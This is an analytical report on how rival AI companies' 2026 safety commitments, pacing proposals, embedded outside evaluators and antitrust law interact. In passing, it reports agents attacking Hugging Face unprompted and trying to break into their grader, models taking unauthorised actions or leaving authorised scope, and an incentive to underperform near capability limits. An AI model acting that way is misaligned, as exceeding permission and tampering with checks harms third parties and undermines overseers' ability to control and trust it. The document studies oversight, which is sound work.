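The best performers may already have been doing much of what they promised. The first seven White House signatories averaged 69 per cent, against about 45 per cent for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain this, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. If so, the early signatories were already closer to compliance, whereas Responsible Care tended to attract dirtier chemical companies. But the measures are very different. Chemical plants had to report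 their emissions even when they looked bad, while an AI company that is good at publicity could score well on disclosure without being any safer.

Public grading might still change companies' behaviour. Future of Life Institute (2026) says its Index is meant to create reputational pressure to offset the commercial pressure to neglect safety. This could work on a company that wants customers or recruits to think it is careful. It could also lead the company to publish more to raise its grade, without improving its testing.

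### Whether the scores follow purpose, size or business

If companies with similar goals kept their commitments equally well, and companies with different goals did not, that would be some evidence that shared rules require shared goals. At first sight, the scores fit this pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they want AI to benefit humanity, and they took the top three places in both the White House scoring and the Index. Meta, which emphasises individual empowerment, came lower in both, and xAI and DeepSeek failed the Index.

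But the top three have much else in common. All three signed the White House commitments in the first round and had frameworks before Seoul. They also mainly offer their best models as services they run themselves, while Meta became known for letting people download its models. A company that intends to give its weights away has less reason to publish how it guards them, and Meta got none of the three points for that commitment. If that commitment were excluded, Meta's score would rise from 67 to 74 per cent, putting it ahead of Amazon, with which it had tied. So the differences in score that seem to come from the companies' purposes may partly come from their business models.

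Size explains little. Apple is one of the world's most valuable companies and came last, while Anthropic, founded only in 2021, came second.

Being a frontier developer seems to matter more. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten signatories averaged 41. Belonging to the Forum could itself earn a company two of the 30 points, but that would explain at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. The rest may reflect the Forum's guidance to its members, their larger safety teams, or the White House having written the promises with such companies in mind. For example, a company that mostly uses other companies' models has few weights to protect.

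Changes in grades over time are a little more informative. Meta and xAI both had a D in the winter 2025 Index, but by the following summer Meta had risen to a D+ and xAI had fallen to an F. A company's ultimate goal presumably changes more slowly than that, so something else must have changed the grades. One possible cause is the Index's new indicators on safety incidents and military use. Another is the companies' conduct, since Meta had published a more detailed framework in the meantime.

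The data cannot show whether purpose matters. The Index covers nine companies, and the White House scoring covers sixteen, most of which are not frontier developers. To separate the effect of purpose from that of business model, researchers would need several developers that sell the same kind of model for different stated purposes, and several with the same stated purpose but different businesses. The industry may never have enough companies for that comparison.

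## What rival AI developers agreed and did in 2026

Audits score each company separately, so they show little about how one company's promises affect another's. The events of 2026 are better evidence because the leading developers responded to one another publicly, and some accepted delays or gave up secrecy for the sake of a rule.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm.

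Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. It dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company in an assurance game is willing to be careful as long as others are, so it would want conditions like these. OpenAI's condition is fairly easy to check because a release is public, but Anthropic's depends on an estimate of who is ahead. If two evenly matched developers both adopted Anthropic's condition, neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have promised to pause, even if both would rather stop. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of commentary hostile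 to Anthropic, Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is too short to count as a significant lead, the promise would almost never apply.

OpenAI's clause could lead one company after another to weaken its safeguards. Suppose a reckless developer releases a hacking model with no filter, and OpenAI responds by relaxing its own filter slightly. Another developer with the same clause could then cite OpenAI's change to justify relaxing its filter too.

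In June the two companies also differed over who should control the pace of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, and that it planned to study how to make a pause credible. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, because companies should not do so alone. These positions are compatible, since a government could order the pause Anthropic had in mind. But OpenAI's position gave the company no reason to slow down before a government acted.

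### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July, avoided that question because it asked only the US government, not the companies, to act. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the frontier companies joined forces to sign it, but only individuals signed.

Policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to turn the letter into policies a government could carry out. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for the claim that AI research is moving quickly towards full automation. They were less sure how much this would speed up AI capabilities or whether it would create severe risks. If pacing became necessary, they would have officials define in advance what level of automation is dangerous. Companies that passed that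 level would get incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, for example towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

That choice would suit companies with different goals. Meta could use the freed computing power to make existing models available to more people, while Anthropic could use it for safety research, and both would follow the same rule. Fist and colleagues also wanted any policy not to systematically disadvantage more cautious developers. They remained unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks.

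### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for asking the industry to slow down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Nobody had asked them to attack the site, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them.

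Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he expects that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, each needing more parties than the last. Anthropic could admit embedded evaluators by itself, and he committed the company to doing so immediately. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need the agreement of the other companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination would be legally difficult without a government's help. In the third step, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above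 all China's, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

Altman agreed publicly that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he added that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal, the technology writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Unlike Altman, they attached no specific promise to their support.

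Zuckerberg was less supportive, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed its own model, Muse, over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). So he was willing to hold a model back but did not want a common rule requiring it, which fits his fear of centralisation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers train on, and President Trump both disagreed with the call for a slowdown (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's sales, although Huang may also have had other reasons for opposing it.

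Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, as calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global AI governance. DeepSeek could admit evaluators without changing its goals. But Amodei proposed evaluators as part of a plan that also aims to keep democratic countries ahead of China, so a Chinese developer that admitted them might seem to endorse that aim. China's government might have rejected any proposal from an American company. Still, a rule that rivals could share will put some of them off if its advocate ties it to a purpose they oppose.

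### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories described four layers of control, including a company's internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But they mostly wrote about what they "believe" and what developers "should" do, and their only firm promise was to meet regularly to discuss standards.

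The signatories have since described the accord differently. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that they had "pledged" to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI wrote that they had "agreed" to independent assessments of their safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November only that the accord "advocated" such steps. If Meta or xAI never admitted an auditor, OpenAI could call that a broken agreement, and the accused company could reply that the text had only recommended one.

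The weak wording probably helps explain why so many companies signed. Huang had opposed a slowdown and Zuckerberg had seen no need for one, but both could sign a text that contained no call for one. The signatories may have agreed on auditing for different reasons, or may have agreed on very little. The access each later gives auditors will be better evidence of how much they agreed than the signatures are.

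### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on pacing, and Altman and Brockman published one on keeping people in control. Both essays would make further progress depend on safety, and neither proposes a complete stop, but they differ on most details.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Most distinctive limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | A limit, which can rise over time, on how capable AI becomes relative to people |
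| Condition for going further | Companies must meet safety thresholds | Companies must show sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold |
| Main measures | Risk assessments, safety tests and days elapsed | Perplexity and other evaluations; at the first threshold, how well developers can monitor a model |
| Outside check | Independent testing and embedded evaluators | None specified |
| Enforcer | Congress, and officials able to block unsafe models | None named |
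| Main reason | Safety work needs time to keep up | People must remain in control of the future |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals as more detailed and explicit than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. The newest is a waiting period for people to study a new model before it influences the next one. Amodei compares it to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. He wants Congress to require the waiting period and allow a qualified agency to extend it.

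According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that goes beyond the existing frontier before using that model for research on later ones, except for safety work. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to require. He has a reason to choose a shorter wait while Anthropic acts alone, because a company that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't wait at all could lose most of its lead.

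The difference in length could matter a great deal. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly five or six weeks apart. With a 14-day wait, each could have helped develop the next for several weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the next model would usually have been finished before the earlier one was allowed to help. The exception for safety work could also weaken the rule, since a model that finds errors in training code for a safety team may also make the next model more capable.

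Altman and Brockman want to limit the capabilities themselves, so they need a way to measure them. They prefer perplexity, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Better models have lower perplexities. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the pieces that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) raised to the power −1/n. For example, a model that gives the right piece a probability of one half the first time and one eighth the second has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely pieces.

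Perplexity suits rivals because it does not depend on what a company thinks AI is for. Anthropic and DeepSeek could both calculate it for the same passage and compare results, provided the passage was in neither model's training data and both companies counted the pieces of text in the same way. But extra training or better tools can make a model much more useful to a hacker without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity also does not directly measure how far a model is from human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Companies now want their models to look as capable as possible, but a limit would give a company near it a reason to make its model look worse than it is.

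They propose that the first threshold should depend on monitorability, or how reliably developers can tell what a model is doing. According to Business Today, Brockman told an interviewer that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computing without showing it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold.

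The companies therefore agree that developers should prove their safeguards before going much further, but they would not always want to stop at the same point. Suppose researchers solved alignment, so that a far more capable system reliably did what people intended, and embedded evaluators confirmed it. Amodei would then have much less reason for delay. Altman and Brockman would still want a limit, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. No one has such a system today, so the two companies can support similar safeguards without resolving this disagreement yet.

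They also say in their essay that they want common rules soon because OpenAI is making "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards." To help establish a shared measure, OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, despite the commercial sensitivity. This is a small but real concession, because competitors can now see how quickly OpenAI has improved. The essay does not commit OpenAI to stop at any particular perplexity.

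Critics thought both companies had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, called for a ban on any AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but suspects that a reluctant company could game any requirement a legislature wrote. He points out that Anthropic already keeps a compliance framework for a California law separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

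### Letting evaluators in

Of the measures in these plans, embedded evaluators are the furthest along in practice. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had earlier compared the companies' safety frameworks. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the removed material.

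OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements covering four organisations. The table compares the agreements' terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
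| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Free to talk only with staff OpenAI has approved |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

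Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks.

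Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge an overpromise that the company wanted to quietly abandon. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

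Short visits have not worked very well before. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged this limitation of their analysis.

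For rivals who want to share rules, what the assessments cover matters even more than their length. Amodei had said that embedded evaluators should verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments does this. They examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. This is useful, but a competitor who read every report still would not know whether OpenAI had kept a promise to test for a month before each release.

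METR could eventually help with OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' standards, because METR now works inside both companies. Without revealing how either company builds its models, it might tell each that the other runs comparable tests. It would need a broader assignment at OpenAI and permission from both companies to compare them.

In a separate investigation, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning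 threshold. An outsider with access had thus publicly questioned whether a company had applied its own rule correctly, which rarely happened when outsiders had only the company's publications to go on.

But readers cannot check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but thought they were right. His reason is serious, since the evidence that would let OpenAI confirm how fast Anthropic is moving might also let OpenAI move faster.

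### What the companies gave up

The other costly acts of 2026 were pauses, delays and withheld releases. For most of them, the public has only the company's word.

| Act | Source of the claim | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer | Anthropic | OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | OpenAI | Amodei had called for pacing, but had not promised to stop training |
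| Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models | Amodei; outsiders can see whether a model appears | Google released four frontier models from mid-October |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Amodei | Had no time to respond by 30 November |

The summer pauses show why similar conduct is weak evidence of a shared rule. OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It had found that its models took unauthorised actions while it was testing them without their usual safeguards against hacking. Axios reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and let each team return only after the team had met set criteria. Each company had its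 own embarrassing incident to deal with, so it might have paused even if the other had not.

OpenAI's September pause is harder to explain as imitation, because Anthropic was not holding back all its most capable models at the time. The pause could be a better example of a company bearing a cost alone. But OpenAI had also had further security incidents by then. Its essay does not give the length of the pause or the income OpenAI lost, so a competitor cannot confirm either from the essay, though an evaluator with access to OpenAI's computing records could.

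Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest case of restraint without an immediate cause. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered it. He wanted time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so he moved the start from November to January. Under the February policy, Anthropic had no obvious duty to do this while its rivals were so close. If his account is right, the company went further than it had promised. METR's staff could probably check that no such training run began in November, but they would need the earlier schedule to confirm that one had been due.

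Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for such a close race. By METR's figures, if Anthropic's progress stopped completely for six weeks, it would lose about as much as it used to achieve in eleven. The actual loss is smaller because other research continues while pretraining waits. By comparison, the speed-up had gained Anthropic the equivalent of about 47 extra weeks at its old pace over the year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) contrasts the speed-up with Amodei's appeal to slow down. The speed-up is not quite evidence that he ignored his own advice, because only the last few weeks of the year METR measured came after his September essay.

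Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, Freedom Bunker reports. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Google kept releasing models, and its fourth release, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November. Hassabis had backed Amodei's plan in September, but in January he had said only that he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused, and Google's releases are consistent with that. Because Google continued, Anthropic's restraint gave it an opportunity that a common rule should have prevented.

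Companies choose which delays to announce and have little reason to announce tests they skipped, so the record of 2026 probably makes developers look more careful than they were. It does show that Anthropic and OpenAI, which explain safety differently, both gave outsiders access, and Apollo's own account confirms part of this. There is much less evidence that either company held back because the other had agreed to do the same. The closest example is Altman's pledge on evaluators, which he made soon after Amodei made his, and OpenAI has so far kept only part of it.

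### Why they might have done it

Conviction is the simplest explanation for the restraint. Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since at least 2016, before Anthropic existed, and a voluntary delay is what we would expect if he believes what he writes. Altman admitted that limits on AI were "not a natural position" for him to be excited about. His sudden change of mind is less convincing than Amodei's long record, but the events of the summer could have changed a sincere person's mind.

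Fear of liability could produce much the same conduct. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a case would want to show that it had taken reasonable care. The lawsuit cannot have caused Altman's pledge in September, although he could have expected one by then. It might help explain why the November terms were narrow, because a company in court has reason to control what its employees tell outsiders. Amodei, however, opposes weakening existing liability and thinks complying with new AI laws should not protect a company from being sued. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding lawsuits would be unlikely to argue for that.

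Others suspect that the large developers want an advantage over smaller ones. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. This could explain why a company would ask for legislation, but not why Anthropic delayed its own model first. Alberto also mentions the possibility that the September essay was marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The company was preparing for that sale in November, and investors might well pay more for a developer known for prudence, though they would presumably dislike a long delay.

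A single company can have all these motives, and they would lead to the same behaviour until circumstances changed. Care that depends on lawsuits would probably weaken if the courts sided with the developers, and care meant to impress investors might not last long after the share sale. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. An extension would be hard to explain as marketing, because Anthropic's shares would already be trading and Google would still be releasing models.

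## How law limits and enforces agreements between rivals

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, limits the conduct rules that rival developers can share. A company may delay its own model, but if it agrees with a rival that both will delay, American courts can find the agreement illegal even if safety was the only motive. Other laws penalise a company for breaking promises it made in public.

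### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements that restrain trade. Suppose two ferry companies each run a midnight crossing. Either may legally cancel its own crossing because its crew is tired. But if they agree to cancel both, they jointly restrict output, and passengers who would have switched to the other boat can't travel.

Courts judge agreements between rivals in one of two ways. The per se rule covers agreements that almost always hurt buyers, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts hold these illegal without examining their effects in each case. The Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison for executives, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

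Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also helps competition, for example by improving a product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have had the same benefit. If AI developers agreed to run a common test before release, a customer might complain that this delayed new models. The developers could answer that the test lets buyers compare models, and the customer might reply that publishing test results would have let them do that too.

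Under US antitrust law, a good cause does not make an agreement to restrict competition legal. A society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow the argument that competition itself is unreasonable. An anonymous expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent authorities from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Developers could still argue that testing makes their models more reliable and so more attractive to buyers. But the argument that a slower race would be safer for the public is very close to the one the Court rejected.

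Governments have also seen companies slow technology down for bad reasons. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled the case.

### Grading four agreements

Courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to AI developers, so the grades below are estimates. They are based partly on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis of the debate that followed Amodei's September essay.

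| Agreement | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Low | Sharing prices, costs or product plans too |
| Common testing standards | Low to moderate | A standard that shuts out some competitors |
| A common release threshold | Moderate to high | Rivals deciding together whether a model may go on sale |
| A joint slowdown | High | Fixed limits on each company's training or releases |

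Sharing information about threats is the safest form of cooperation under antitrust law because it leaves each company free to compete. If Anthropic finds a trick that makes chatbots explain how to grow a pathogen, it can warn OpenAI without raising ChatGPT's price or lowering its quality. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, published a statement saying that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers the statement a useful model for AI threats, but doubts that it settles anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

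Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and courts usually judge these standards by the rule of reason. The danger is that some rivals may be unable to meet a standard for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a test that assumes the developer runs its model on its own servers would exclude companies that let customers download theirs.

A release threshold restricts what customers can buy, but only until a company meets it, and each company can do that at its own speed. The companies could reduce the legal risk by having an independent body write the threshold and then deciding separately whether to adopt it. But separate decisions give each company less assurance that the others will comply.

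A joint slowdown limits output most directly. A court might apply the per se rule to it, although courts are often reluctant to do so with unfamiliar kinds of agreement. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the rules that most depend on every company joining.

The obvious way to succeed in an assurance game is for one company to tell the other, "We'll wait if you will," but the law also makes this risky. A plaintiff could use that sentence as evidence of an illegal agreement. An evaluator working inside both companies might reassure them instead, but courts can also find an agreement between rivals who coordinate through a go-between. It would be much safer legally for the evaluator to confirm that both companies run similar tests than to pass on their release dates.

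### The lawsuit over the September essay

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduces the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

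The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals within hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they say it began in July and cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of that month.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) explains. This weakens the argument they base on the letter, because the letter was itself a request to the government. American law also generally protects such joint requests.

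The September replies are better evidence. A court can infer an agreement from what companies say and do, even without a signed contract, but similar opinions or behaviour aren't enough on their own. Altman made the only specific promise in the replies, and it was to admit evaluators, not to slow down. Google's autumn releases suggest that the company wasn't keeping to any pact to slow down. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown had harmed them, which would be hard without the companies' internal schedules.

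The dispute is mostly about who should make decisions about safety. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also believes that AI could kill everyone, but he fears leaving safety to private deals between profit-making companies. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Supreme Court reached much the same conclusion in the engineers' case.

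The case appears to be at an early stage, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a survey from 8 November, lists it as a new lawsuit. Even if the lawsuit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives not to reply to the next such essay.

### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October the request had apparently grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

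OpenAI has been less insistent on an exemption. Altman said the company didn't need to wait for one before starting work, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety. The three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

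Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told an audience in Washington that, in his personal opinion, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that established companies were asking for barriers to keep newcomers out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

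Critics of an exemption include two officials from the previous administration. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that there is more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. One favoured the Justice Department's business review letters, in which the department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described.

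Neither guidance nor a letter binds private plaintiffs, such as those who brought the September lawsuit. Judges may find an agency's view persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. An act of Congress would give companies much firmer protection.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different agreements in mind. Kanter and Woodward are probably right that developers can share threats and develop tests under existing law. Their assurances are of little use for a joint slowdown, which Kanter would probably regard as a cartel. If Congress believes developers should slow down together, it can exempt their agreement or order the slowdown itself. An order would avoid the antitrust problem, since no company would have to agree with a rival.

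### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an exemption. The announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage that would let companies share information about threats. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, but the announcement doesn't mention these agreements.

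The companies would have to notify the head of the antitrust division before starting, describing the specific risk and the restriction they planned. They would not need approval, and the notice would stay secret. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a risk on the bill's list, which includes weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control and theft by hostile states. The bill would not cover a delay meant to protect jobs.

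The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall. A pause might do so if it let a careless developer overtake several careful ones.

The bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, as Banks's office says, but only in the part about sharing information. The omission elsewhere may matter less than it seems, because companies that used a delay to raise prices would struggle to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose. Adding a sentence that extends the prohibition to the rest of the bill would remove the doubt.

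An earlier version gave officials more power. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, companies would have notified the FTC too. Either agency could have ended the exemption if it found that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The July bill leaves that decision to a court and makes it harder for a sceptical official such as Ferguson to intervene.

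Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Schiff and Banks also submitted their proposal as an amendment to the defence bill for 2027. The U.S. Senate's *Text of Amendments* records it as lying on the table, meaning the Senate had not taken it up. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026), the House version is with the Judiciary Committee.

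Meta and Anthropic could use the bill's exemption while disagreeing about what AI is for, but each would have to show that it joined a particular delay to reduce a particular danger. A company that joined mainly to catch up with the leader would not qualify. The exemption therefore requires rivals to share a narrow purpose, much like the one a capability threshold needs.

### The objection that common rules favour large companies

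Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

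Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, notes that American developers called for pacing just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks they have both safety concerns and commercial anxieties. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many of the safety concerns are genuine but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both spoke to Tom's Hardware for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

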